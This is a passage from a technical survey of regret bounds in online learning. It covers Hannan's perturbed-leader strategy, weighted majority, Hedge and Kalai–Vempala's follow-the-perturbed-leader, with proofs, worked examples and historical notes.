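The proof compares Hannan's player with an imaginary one who sees the opponent's current move before choosing. Let $e_t$ be a vector with a 1 for the opponent's move in round $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $a_t$ be the column of the loss matrix for the player's action in that round. The player's loss is the inner product $e_ta_t$. Hannan's player chooses $a_t$ using $c_{t-1}$. The imaginary player plays $a_{t+1}$ in round $t$, because that action is chosen using $c_t$, which includes the opponent's move in round $t$.

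The regret splits into two parts:

$$\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_ta_{t+1}-\varphi(c_T)\right]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t(a_t-a_{t+1}).$$

The part in brackets is the imaginary player's regret. The other part is the extra loss from acting one round too early, which is small if the choice changes little from round to round.

To bound the first part, Hannan used summation by parts, which rewrites a sum of products in terms of running totals. Since $e_t=c_t-c_{t-1}$, the imaginary player's total loss is

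$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_ta_{t+1}=c_Ta_{T+1}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_{t-1}(a_t-a_{t+1}).$$

Without noise, $a_{T+1}$ is the best action against the final counts, so the first term on the right equals the benchmark $\varphi(c_T)$. Each term in the sum on the right is zero or negative, because $a_t$ is the best action against $c_{t-1}$ and so does at least as well against those counts as $a_{t+1}$. The imaginary player therefore never does worse than the best fixed action.

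Li's exact results for binary prediction include this imaginary player, who counts the current outcome before predicting it. If zeros and ones alternate for 10,000 rounds, the player is right in every odd round and tosses a coin in every even one, which gives 2,500 expected errors. The real majority rule, which counts only past outcomes, makes 7,500 expected errors. The best fixed prediction makes 5,000, so counting the current outcome turns a regret of 2,500 into a gain of 2,500.

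Noise costs the imaginary player something, because $a_t$ is now the best action against $c_{t-1}+h_{t-1}z$ instead of $c_{t-1}$. This gives only the weaker inequality

$$c_{t-1}(a_t-a_{t+1})\le h_{t-1}\,z(a_{t+1}-a_t).$$

A similar inequality holds for the final counts. Adding all of these together cancels most of the noise terms, provided that the noise scale never falls. What remains is at most $h_T(z_1+\dots+z_m)|B|$. In other words, the falsified record ends up with $h_T(z_1+\dots+z_m)$ imaginary moves, and each can mislead the player by at most $|B|$. The draws have an average of one half, so the expected cost of the noise is at most

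$$h_T\,\frac m2\,|B|=\tfrac12\sqrt{6mT}\,|B|.$$

The lower bound in Theorem 6 also comes from this quantity. Follow the leader without noise never has negative regret, and adding noise can lower its regret by at most this amount.

### How far one round can move the choice

The second part of the regret depends on how much the distribution of the player's choices changes when the record grows by one round. Dividing the falsified record by the noise scale doesn't change the best action, because it scales all the counts equally. So the player in effect responds to $c_{t-1}/h_{t-1}+z$ in round $t$ and to $c_t/h_t+z$ in the next round. Each of these points is uniformly distributed over a cube with sides of length 1, and the two cubes differ only in position.

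If the cubes overlap almost completely, the player's choices in the two rounds have almost the same distribution. If the second cube is the first shifted by $v_i$ in each direction $i$, a random point of the first lies outside the second in direction $i$ with probability at most $|v_i|$. The share of the cube outside the overlap is therefore at most the sum of the $|v_i|$. On the overlap the expected losses are equal, and elsewhere they differ by at most $|B|$. Kalai and Vempala use the same overlap argument in a shorter modern proof.

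The cube moves from one round to the next for two reasons. The new move shifts it by $1/h_t$, and dividing the old counts by a slightly larger noise scale shifts it by at most $(t-1)(1/h_{t-1}-1/h_t)$. Adding these shifts over all rounds gives

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1{h_t}-\frac{T}{h_T}\le\tfrac12\sqrt{6mT},$$

because $\sum 1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$. For binary prediction, the total shift in round $t$ is at most about $0.87/\sqrt t$. In round 100, at most 9 per cent of the cube falls outside the overlap, and in round 10,000 less than 1 per cent does.

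The instability therefore costs at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{6mT}\,|B|$, the same as the noise. Together they give Hannan's upper bound of $\sqrt{6mT}\,|B|$.

### Too little noise and too much

The effect of the noise is easiest to see if its scale $h$ stays the same throughout the game. The argument above then bounds the regret by

$$\left(\frac{hm}{2}+\frac Th\right)|B|,$$

where the first term is the cost of the noise and the second is the cost of the instability. For binary prediction with $T=10{,}000$, this is $h+10{,}000/h$. The table compares it with the actual expected regret on two sequences, one that alternates and one in which it rains every day.

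| Noise scale | Bound on regret | Regret when rain and dry alternate | Regret when it always rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 475 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 5 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.5 | 1,667 |

With a noise scale of 1, a one-day lead decides the forecast, so the strategy is the majority rule with coin tosses for ties, and it fails on the alternating sequence. A noise scale of 10,000 makes the forecaster almost impossible to exploit but very slow to learn. After 1,000 consecutive rainy days, it would still forecast "dry" about 40 per cent of the time.

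The bound is smallest at $h=100$, where each of its two terms contributes 100. In general, the best constant scale is $\sqrt{2T/m}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{2mT}\,|B|$, but a player has to know $T$ in advance to use it. Hannan's growing noise doesn't require knowing $T$, but its bound is $\sqrt3$ times as large, 346 instead of 200.

Growing noise can perform better than constant noise despite its larger bound. It starts small, so if it rains every day the forecaster expects only 0.6 errors, compared with 17 for a constant scale of 100. On the alternating sequence the regrets are close, at 57 for growing noise and 50 for constant noise. A harder sequence for growing noise alternates for 9,800 rounds and then ends with 200 rainy days. Its regret is about 85, still only a quarter of Hannan's bound. About 56 of this comes from the alternating rounds, where the forecast leans slightly the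 wrong way every second day. The other 29 comes from the final spell, when the noise makes the forecaster slower to recognise that rain has taken the lead.

Li also studies a method that Gilliland introduced in 2004, which produces noise without the player having to choose its scale. Before each prediction, the player draws $t-1$ outcomes at random, with replacement, from the $t-1$ past outcomes and predicts the majority in the sample. The random error in the sample grows like $\sqrt t$, as Hannan's noise does, when the past outcomes are evenly split, and is zero when they are all the same. Gilliland and Jung proved in 2006 that this method is no-regret for binary prediction. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of errors that the best fixed prediction makes, so it is much smaller than $\sqrt T$ when one outcome is rare. For choosing between two experts, Li could prove the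 no-regret property only for certain classes of sequences.

### Other noise and more actions

Theorem 6 requires uniform noise. Hannan's earlier Theorem 3 allows other distributions, as long as the noise in the difference between any two actions' losses isn't too concentrated. After scaling, this noise must fall in any interval with probability at most $L$ times the interval's length. For uniform noise and binary prediction, $L=1$.

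For each pair of actions, the proof of Theorem 3 bounds the probability that one more round makes the player switch from one action to the other. Adding up the possible changes in loss over all pairs introduces a factor of $N^2/4$, where $N$ is the number of actions. This is the largest possible sum of the pairwise differences between $N$ numbers in an interval of length 1, and it occurs when half of them are at each end. The noise part of the bound stays the same, except that the expected sum of the draws may no longer be $m/2$. The instability part is multiplied by $LN^2/4$.

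Theorem 4 applies this result to uniform noise in a game of unknown length. The best noise scale is then $N\sqrt{3t/(2m)}$, and the bound is

$$N\sqrt{\tfrac32\,mT}\;|B|.$$

The bound in Theorem 4 is $N/2$ times the bound in Theorem 6, so the two are equal for binary prediction, but Theorem 4's is five times as large with ten actions. Theorem 6 improves on Theorem 4 by comparing the two cubes as a whole, so the number of actions doesn't enter.

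The factor $N^2/4$ makes Theorem 3 useless when the player has infinitely many actions, such as the thresholds in Robbins's testing problem. Jílovec and Šubert (1967), in *Repetitive play of a game against nature*, noted that Hannan had proved his results only for finite games, except with noise of a special type. They extended the theorem to infinitely many actions for an opponent with two moves. Their proof has the same two parts as Hannan's, but it replaces the count of pairs with the total amount that the loss of the best response can rise and fall as the opponent's frequencies change. This total stays finite however many actions there are. The player can also use actions slightly worse than the best response, if the shortfall shrinks quickly enough.

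### The cost of many experts

Although the number of actions doesn't appear in Theorem 6, the number of the opponent's moves does, and this makes the bound weak for choosing among experts. With $N$ experts who can each be right or wrong, the opponent has $2^N$ possible moves in a round, one for each combination. Chen shows that the upper bound then becomes

$$\sqrt{6\cdot2^N\,T}.$$

The same bound holds for fractional losses between 0 and 1. With two experts, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 490, or 0.05 per round. With ten experts it is about 7,838, or 0.78 per round, which is a weak guarantee because no expert can lose more than 1 per round. The ten-expert bound would fall to 0.05 per round after about 2.5 million rounds.

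The strategy is no-regret for any fixed number of experts. But each additional expert doubles the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee, because the player adds noise to the count of every combination, including those that never occur. Later algorithms work directly with the experts' total losses, and the number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts.

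## The experts problem and exponential weights

Algorithms that work directly with the experts' losses came from machine learning, where researchers often had several prediction programs for the same task and didn't know which would do best. Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992), a revision of papers from 1989, studies a master algorithm that receives the yes-or-no predictions of every program in a pool before making its own. They count its mistakes on the worst possible sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence comes from.

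Such a master is useful when a program has a setting that nobody knows how to choose. If the right value lies somewhere between 1 and 1,024, a user can run eleven copies of the program, set to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and let the master combine them. One copy is always within a factor of two of the right setting, and eleven copies take little computing power to run.

### Voting with weights

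Suppose first that one of the $N$ experts never makes a mistake. The master can then use the halving algorithm, which predicts with the majority of the experts who have been right every time so far. Each time the master is wrong, at least half of these experts are wrong too and drop out, so the master makes at most $\log_2N$ mistakes, which means at most nine with 1,000 experts. The algorithm fails if every expert errs at least once, because then no experts remain.

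The weighted majority algorithm reduces an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing the expert:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, add up the weights of the experts who say "yes" and of those who say "no", and predict with the heavier side.
3. If the prediction was wrong, multiply the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

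The proof follows the total weight. When the master makes a mistake, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of the total, so the total falls to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of what it was. After $M$ mistakes it is at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. But an expert who has made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of at least $\beta^m$, and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

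$$M\le\frac{\ln N+m\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

Blum (1998) bounds the master's mistakes by $2.41\,(m+\log_2N)$ when each mistake halves an expert's weight. If the best of ten experts makes 20 mistakes, the master makes at most 56. Multiplying the weight by $\beta=0.9$ instead lowers the multiple of $m$ to 2.05, but with ten experts it raises the term that depends on $N$ from 8 mistakes to 45. It therefore gives a smaller bound only in long games where even the best expert makes many mistakes.

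Littlestone and Warmuth also show that if $k$ of the $N$ experts make at most $m$ mistakes each, $\ln(N/k)$ replaces $\ln N$ in the bound. A pool of 1,000 with 500 such experts therefore has the same bound as a pool of two with one.

No choice of $\beta$ brings the multiple of $m$ below 2, because an opponent can make any deterministic master wrong in every round. If two experts always disagree, the better one is wrong in at most half the rounds. Littlestone and Warmuth, like Hannan, solve this by randomising. Their algorithm picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight and repeats that expert's prediction. Its long-run error rate can come as close to the best expert's as the user likes.

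In the 1990s Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund, David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth studied forecasters who know a limit on how many mistakes the best expert will make. They found a nearly optimal guarantee for forecasters that don't use randomness, but left open how much randomness helps. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) shows that the best guarantee with randomness is half of theirs, apart from negligible terms, for every number of experts and every limit.

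### Hedge

Vladimir Vovk published a more general weighting method in 1990, which covers a large class of loss functions. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues concentrated on the absolute loss. Chen reviews their results, which include a forecaster with the smallest possible worst-case regret when $T$ is known. It is expensive to run, because each forecast requires minimising a function that looks ahead over all the remaining rounds. They therefore also gave a faster method based on weights, with a regret of at most

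$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln(N+1)}+\tfrac12\log_2(N+1).$$

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, removed predictions from the problem. They describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed stake among them, and afterwards he sees how each one did. He needs to know only each friend's loss, a number between 0 and 1, and not which horses they backed or why. An adversary may choose these losses after seeing how he divided the stake.

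Their algorithm is Hedge. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2015), in *Random Walk Perturbations for Online Combinatorial Optimization*, use another common name for it, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. With a learning rate $\eta>0$, it works as follows:

1. Start every expert with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide each weight by the total to get the probabilities $p_{i,t}$.
3. Choose expert $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$, or divide the stake in these proportions.
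4. When the losses $\ell_{i,t}$ appear, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$.

After $t$ rounds, expert $i$ with total loss $L_{i,t}$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$. Freund and Schapire write $\beta$ for $e^{-\eta}$, so a loss of 1 multiplies an expert's weight by $\beta$, as a mistake does in weighted majority. Unlike weighted majority, Hedge updates the weights in every round, even when its own choice was good.

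The first three days of the earlier rain example show the arithmetic. Expert A forecast 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and expert B forecast 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. It rained on days 1 and 3. The learning rate is 1, and the forecaster announces the weighted average of the two forecasts.

| Day | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | Forecast | A's loss | B's loss | Hedge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
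| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.549 | 0.599 | 0.459 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.450 | 0.680 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.320 |
| Total | | | | | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.179 |

After day 1, A's weight is $e^{-0.2}=0.819$ and B's is $e^{-0.6}=0.549$, so A's probability is $0.819/1.368=0.599$. B then does better on day 2 and moves slightly ahead. Hedge's regret over the three days is 0.179, worse than the 0.1 from always averaging A and B equally. But if all six days of the original example repeat a hundred times, equal averaging has a regret of 30, while Hedge's levels off at about 1.1 because nearly all the weight moves to A.

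The forecaster can safely average the experts' forecasts when the loss is convex in the forecast, as absolute and squared loss are, because the loss of an average is then never more than the average of the losses. For other losses, the forecaster has to pick one expert at random, and the same guarantee holds in expectation.

### Why the regret is small

The proof again tracks the total weight, $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, which starts at $W_0=N$. Let $h_t=\sum_i p_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ be Hedge's expected loss in round $t$, $H_T$ its total over $T$ rounds, and $L^*$ the best expert's total loss.

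The final weight can't be less than the best expert's own weight, so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ge-\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

In each round the total weight changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}.$$

This is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an expert drawn with Hedge's probabilities. To bound it, let $\psi(s)=\ln E\,e^{-sX}$. Then $\psi(0)=0$ and the slope of $\psi$ at zero is $-h_t$. Its second derivative is the variance of $X$ under a reweighted set of probabilities. A number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above $\tfrac14$, so Taylor's theorem gives

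$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\le-\eta h_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over all rounds and combining it with the lower limit gives

$$-\eta L^*-\ln N\le-\eta H_T+\frac{\eta^2T}{8},$$

and dividing by $\eta$ turns this into the bound on regret:

$$H_T-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

In the three-day example, the logarithm of $W_3/W_0$ is $-1.09$, and the argument places it between $-1.69$ and $-0.80$.

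The two terms pull in opposite directions, like the two costs in Hannan's proof. A small $\eta$ makes Hedge slow to abandon bad experts, and a large one makes it nearly the same as following the leader. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 2,304 for $\eta=0.001$ and 1,252 for $\eta=1$. The terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}},\qquad\text{where}\qquad H_T-L^*\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

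Here the best $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the bound is 107, or 0.011 per round. Going from ten experts to a thousand raises the bound only to 186. When there are many experts and many rounds, no algorithm can improve on the constant $\tfrac12$, as a later section explains.

This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$. A forecaster who doesn't know it can restart Hedge after 1, 3, 7, 15 rounds and so on, so that each period is twice as long as the one before, and tune $\eta$ for each period. The bounds for the periods form a geometric series, and their sum is at most 3.42 times the bound for known $T$. Each restart also discards what the forecaster has learned, but the regret still grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

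### When the best expert is good

A bound of 107 isn't much use if the best expert makes only five mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Freund and Schapire prove one that shrinks with the best expert's loss. Instead of the variance, they use the fact that $\beta^x$ is a convex function of $x$, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line $1-(1-\beta)x$. The total weight in round $t$ therefore changes by a factor of at most

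$$1-(1-\beta)h_t\le e^{-(1-\beta)h_t}.$$

The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives

$$H_T\le\frac{L^*\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

If the forecaster knows in advance that $L^*$ is at most some number $\tilde L$, a suitable $\beta$ turns this into

$$H_T-L^*\le\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln N}+\ln N.$$

| Limit on the best expert's loss | Bound on regret with ten experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 24 |
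| 1,000 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 217 |

None of these numbers depends on how long the game lasts. In a game of 10,000 rounds, this bound is smaller than 107 if the best expert loses less than about 0.24 per round. When the best expert loses more, the bound that uses the variance is smaller, by a factor of up to two.

When some expert is certain to be perfect, $\beta$ can be zero. Hedge then picks at random among the experts with a perfect record, which amounts to following the leader with random tie-breaking. This is a good strategy here, even against an adversary. Following the leader becomes dangerous only when the leader can fail and the lead can change repeatedly. Warmuth (2015), in *Follow the leader with Dropout perturbations*, describes an opponent who gives each tied leader one unit of loss in turn. One sweep through $N$ leaders adds about $\ln N$ to the player's expected loss and only 1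 to the best expert's loss.

Forecasters rarely know a good limit on $L^*$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues handle this by starting with a low guess and restarting with a higher one whenever their own loss exceeds what the guess allows. For the absolute loss and at least seven experts, Chen reports their bound on the regret as

$$4\sqrt{L^*\ln N}+2.8\ln N.$$

With ten experts and a loss of 100 for the best one, this bound is 67 instead of 24, but the forecaster doesn't need to know $L^*$ or $T$.

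### What the weights added to Hannan's theorem

Freund and Schapire point out that a player can also use Hedge in repeated games. If the player treats each action as an expert that always recommends that action, Hedge does almost as well as the best fixed action, even if the player doesn't know the rules of the game and sees only the losses. They refer to Hannan's work when they discuss this.

For binary prediction over 10,000 rounds, Hannan's Theorem 6 gives a regret bound of 346, while Hedge's bound is 59. Hannan's bound grows with the number of moves available to the opponent, and Hedge's grows with the logarithm of the number of actions available to the player. If the opponent has two moves, Hannan's bound is smaller only when the player has more than 26 billion actions. The comparison slightly favors Hedge, though, because Hannan's strategy can be used without knowing the number of rounds,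 $T$.

The difference is far larger for the experts problem. Chen converts it to a finite game in which the opponent has $m=2^N$ moves, one for each combination of right and wrong experts, so Hannan's bound becomes $\sqrt{3\cdot2^{N+1}\,T}$.

| Experts | Hannan's bound after Chen's conversion | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 490 | 59 |
| 5 | 1,386 | 90 |
| 10 | 7,838 | 107 |
| 20 | 250,828 | 122 |

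Regret cannot exceed 10,000 over the table's 10,000 rounds, so the bound for 20 experts gives no information. Chen knew Freund and Schapire's result and argued that the converted strategy had two advantages. It requires neither $T$ nor a limit on the best expert's loss, and it comes with a lower bound on the regret.

The exponential growth in the table comes from the conversion, which makes the proof count noise that hardly affects the choice, so the table doesn't show that perturbing the leader is a poor method for choosing among experts. With ten experts, the player adds imaginary rounds of 1,024 kinds, one for each combination of right and wrong experts. By round 10,000 there are about 3,919 of these rounds, and the proof allows for each one to mislead the player by a full point. But each expert is wrong in half of the combinations, so the noise raises every expert's total by roughly 1,960,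 and a rise shared by all the experts doesn't change who leads.

Subtracting the shared part leaves each expert's total with a small, nearly normal random error. The error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t/8}$, or about 35 after 10,000 rounds, regardless of the number of experts. Errors of different experts are uncorrelated.

A better proof can use this. Abernethy, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing*, treat noise as a way of smoothing the best expert's total, which otherwise has sharp corners where the leader changes. The regret then has two parts, one that depends on how far the smoothed total is from the true one and another that depends on how quickly the smoothed total's slope changes. If we treat the errors in the converted strategy as exactly normal, this method bounds its regret with ten experts by about 270. So the strategy Chen took from Hannan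 was already good for ten experts, and the 7,838 overstated its regret by a factor of at least 29.

Kalai and Vempala avoid the conversion by adding noise to each expert's total directly. They subtract an independent exponential random number with mean $1/\varepsilon$ from each total and choose the smallest result. The expected loss is at most

$$(1+\varepsilon)L^*+\frac{O(\log N)}{\varepsilon},$$

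which has the same form as the guarantee for randomised weighted majority. Warmuth describes a version that doesn't even require choosing the amount of noise. Before each choice, the player deletes each point of past loss with probability one half, independently for every expert and round, and follows the leader on what is left. This matches the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor. Deleting whole rounds at random instead, so that all experts lose the same part of their record, can fail completely.

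### Hedge as a perturbed leader

For one particular kind of noise, a perturbed leader and Hedge choose experts with exactly the same probabilities. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest river level in a year. A standard Gumbel variable $G$ satisfies

$$P(G\le x)=\exp(-e^{-x}).$$

In each round, draw an independent $G_i$ for every expert and choose the one with the smallest value of $L_i-G_i/\eta$, where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far. This is the expert with the largest $V_i=G_i-\eta L_i$. Let $w_i=e^{-\eta L_i}$ be Hedge's weight for expert $i$, and let $W$ be the sum of the weights. Shifting a Gumbel variable by $-\eta L_i$ gives

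$$P(V_i\le x)=\exp\left(-e^{-(x+\eta L_i)}\right)=\exp(-w_ie^{-x}),$$

and the density of $V_i$ is $w_ie^{-x}\exp(-w_ie^{-x})$. Expert $i$ wins if $V_i$ takes some value $x$ and every other $V_j$ is below it. The probability of this is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w_ie^{-x}\exp(-w_ie^{-x})\prod_{j\ne i}\exp(-w_je^{-x})\,dx$$
$$=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w_ie^{-x}\exp(-We^{-x})\,dx.$$

Substituting $u=e^{-x}$ gives

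$$w_i\int_0^\infty e^{-Wu}\,du=\frac{w_i}{W},$$

which is Hedge's probability for expert $i$.

The two methods therefore have the same expected loss in every round, so the bound $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln N}$ also applies to this perturbed leader. Against an oblivious adversary, the player could draw the noise once and use it for the whole game without changing the expected loss. An adaptive adversary could work out the noise from the player's past choices, so the player would need to draw new noise each round.

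Other kinds of noise come close to Hedge. Xiao (2015), in *Move from Perturbed scheme to exponential weighting average*, calculates that with exponential noise and two experts, the player picks an expert who is $c$ points behind with probability $\tfrac12e^{-\varepsilon c}$. Hedge's probability is $e^{-\eta c}/(1+e^{-\eta c})$. Both are one half when the experts are level. For $\varepsilon=\eta$ and a gap of $3/\eta$, they are 0.025 and 0.047, so the player picks a trailing expert somewhat less often with exponential noise. With Hannan's uniform noise, the player never picks the trailing expert once the gap is large enough.

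According to Abernethy and colleagues, Adam Kalai first described the Gumbel result privately and Warmuth wrote it up in a short note in 2009. It seems to have been common knowledge much earlier among researchers who study models of random choice. Abernethy and colleagues also connect noise to a different way of steadying the leader, in which the player adds a penalty for concentrating on a few experts. Hedge's probabilities are those that minimise

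$$\sum_ip_iL_i+\frac1\eta\sum_ip_i\ln p_i.$$

When the decision is a single number, such as the weight on the first of two experts, they show that every continuous noise distribution with a finite mean corresponds to a penalty of this kind, and that every suitable penalty corresponds to a noise distribution. The correspondence doesn't always hold when the decision consists of several numbers.

### A theorem found several times

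Others rediscovered Hannan's strategy itself while the literature on weights was growing. One case is Foster and Vohra's 1993 rule for choosing between two forecasters. As Chen describes it, let $D$ be the second forecaster's total loss minus the first's after $t-1$ rounds. The rule picks the first forecaster with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{D}{2(t-1)^s},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $s$ is at least one half and less than 1. This is the same as adding a uniform random error between $-(t-1)^s$ and $(t-1)^s$ to the gap and then following the leader. With $s=\tfrac12$, which Chen found to be the best choice, a forecaster who is 4 points ahead after 100 rounds has a 70 per cent chance of being picked.

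Gilliland and Ramamoorthi list this rule and a predictor for arbitrary sequences, published in 1992 by Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman, as unrecognised Hannan strategies. Foster and Vohra wrote for an operations research journal and Feder and his colleagues for an information theory journal, and neither group was working on compound decisions.

Gilliland and Ramamoorthi partly blame the paper's cryptic notation for its obscurity, and say that for a long time only Hannan's students and a few others knew what it contained. Hannan seldom went to conferences and was reluctant to submit work he could still improve. The paper also appeared in a volume on game theory, and its title, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*, contains none of the words "expert", "forecast" and "regret" that later readers would have searched for. This may be partly why computer scientists looking for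 ways to combine predictions overlooked it, but that is a guess.

Hannan's work gained recognition in the 1990s. Freund and Schapire cited his paper in 1995, and in 1998 both Freund and Foster spoke at a meeting that Hannan's department held in his honour. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi think the term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in a 2001 paper by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In 2006 the *New York Times* used Hannan's work as an example in an article headlined "Pity the Scientist who Discovers the Discovered", but misspelled his name as "James Hanna".

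## Perturbed leaders for very large sets of experts

Hedge's regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, but updating every weight separately takes time proportional to that number. Separate updates are easy with ten forecasters but often impossible when each expert is a combination of many small choices.

In a computer network laid out as a square grid, with 21 nodes along each side and one-way links that run right or down, a packet travelling from the top left to the bottom right crosses 40 links. The network has 840 links but about 138 billion such routes. If each link delays a packet by between 0 and 1 millisecond and every route is an expert, Hedge's regret bound after a million packets is 0.14 milliseconds per packet. To achieve that bound, the sender would have to update 138 billion weights after each packet.

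Kalai and Vempala store one total for each link instead. Before each packet, the sender:

1. draws a random number for every link,
2. adds it to the link's total delay so far, and
3. runs an ordinary shortest-path routine on the results and uses the route it returns.

Afterwards the sender learns the delay on every link. Routes that share a link also share its noise, so 840 draws are enough to perturb all 138 billion routes.

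Exponential weights can also handle this problem. As Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, Takimoto and Warmuth had already found an efficient way to imitate Hedge's probabilities over routes without listing the routes. But such a method relies on the structure of one particular problem, whereas the perturbed leader needs only an offline routine, which finds the best decision when all the losses are known.

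### The linear model and its guarantee

In Kalai and Vempala's general model, a decision is a vector $d$ of $n$ numbers from some permitted set, and the losses in round $t$ form another vector $s_t$. The player's loss is the inner product $d\cdot s_t$. A route is a vector with a 1 for each link it uses and a 0 for every other link, and $s_t$ lists the links' delays. In the ordinary experts problem, $d$ has a single 1, in the position of the chosen expert. The offline routine computes

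$$M(s)=\arg\min_{d}\; d\cdot s.$$

In each round, the player draws a noise vector $p_t$ and chooses $M(s_1+\dots+s_{t-1}+p_t)$. Kalai and Vempala study two kinds of noise:

- In FPL($\varepsilon$), each entry of $p_t$ is uniform between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$.
- In FPL*($\varepsilon$), each entry has a random sign and an exponentially distributed size with mean $1/\varepsilon$.

Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best fixed decision. Their Theorem 1.1 uses three more constants. $D$ is an upper limit on the difference between any two decisions, added up over all $n$ entries. $R$ is an upper limit on the size of the loss in one round, and $A$ is an upper limit on the sum of the sizes of the entries of $s_t$. For $0<\varepsilon\le1$ and any sequence of losses, the theorem gives

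$$E[\text{loss of FPL}(\varepsilon)]\le L^*+\varepsilon RAT+\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

If decisions and losses have no negative entries, it also gives

$$E[\text{loss of FPL*}(\varepsilon/2A)]\le(1+\varepsilon)L^*+\frac{4AD(1+\ln n)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the bound for uniform noise, $D/\varepsilon$ is the cost of the noise and $\varepsilon RAT$ is the cost of instability, as in Hannan's proof. The best choice is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{D/(RAT)}$, for which the regret is at most $2\sqrt{DRAT}$. With exponential noise and a suitable $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most

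$$4\sqrt{L^*AD(1+\ln n)}+4AD(1+\ln n),$$

which doesn't grow with $T$ if some decision has no loss at all.

In the grid network, two routes can differ in up to 80 links ($D=80$), a route's delay is at most 40 milliseconds ($R=40$), and the delays on all links add up to at most 840 milliseconds ($A=840$). After a million packets, the bound for uniform noise is 3.3 milliseconds per packet, about 23 times the bound for Hedge. Much of the gap comes from $A$, which allows for all 840 links being slow at once. If at most ten links had any delay in a given round, $A$ and $R$ would both be 10, and the bound would fall to 0.18 milliseconds.

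Neu and Valko (2026), in *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses*, which they first presented in 2014, prove a bound for exponential noise that doesn't contain $A$. If every route uses at most $k$ links, the regret is at most

$$2k\sqrt{2L^*(1+\ln n)},$$

provided that $L^*$ isn't very small. If the best route in the grid takes 20 milliseconds on average, this is 1.4 milliseconds per packet after a million packets. The bound also holds when links break down at random. The benchmark is then the best fixed rule for choosing among whichever routes are open.

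### Why the leader rarely changes

Theorem 1.1 gives a weak bound for the ordinary experts problem. All $N$ experts can lose 1 in the same round, so $A=N$, and the bound grows with $N$ instead of $\log N$. Kalai and Vempala separately prove a bound that grows with $\log N$ for the experts version of their algorithm, which subtracts exponential noise $p_i$ with mean $1/\varepsilon$ from expert $i$'s total loss.

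Against a fixed sequence of losses the player can keep the same noise throughout, so the proof treats the noise as an imaginary round 0 in which expert $i$ has loss $-p_i$. From then on the player follows the leader, so the player's total is again at most the final leader's total plus the number of leader changes. It remains to show that leader changes are rare and that round 0 has little effect on the bound.

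Suppose expert $i$ leads at the start of a round. This means that $p_i$ is at least some threshold $v$, which depends on the experts' totals and on the other experts' noise. If $i$ then loses $c$, it certainly keeps the lead if $p_i>v+c$. For exponential noise,

$$P(p_i>v+c\mid p_i\ge v)=\frac{e^{-\varepsilon(v+c)}}{e^{-\varepsilon v}}=e^{-\varepsilon c}\ge1-\varepsilon c.$$

The leader therefore changes with probability at most $\varepsilon c$, and $c$ is the player's loss in that round. So the expected number of changes over all rounds is at most $\varepsilon E[L_T]$, where $L_T$ is the player's total loss.

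The leader after round 0 is the expert with the largest draw, so including round 0 reduces the player's total by $\max_i p_i$. If $b$ is the best expert, the final leader's total including round 0 is at most $L^*-p_b$. Together these give

$$E[L_T]\le L^*-E[p_b]+E\left[\max_i p_i\right]+\varepsilon E[L_T].$$

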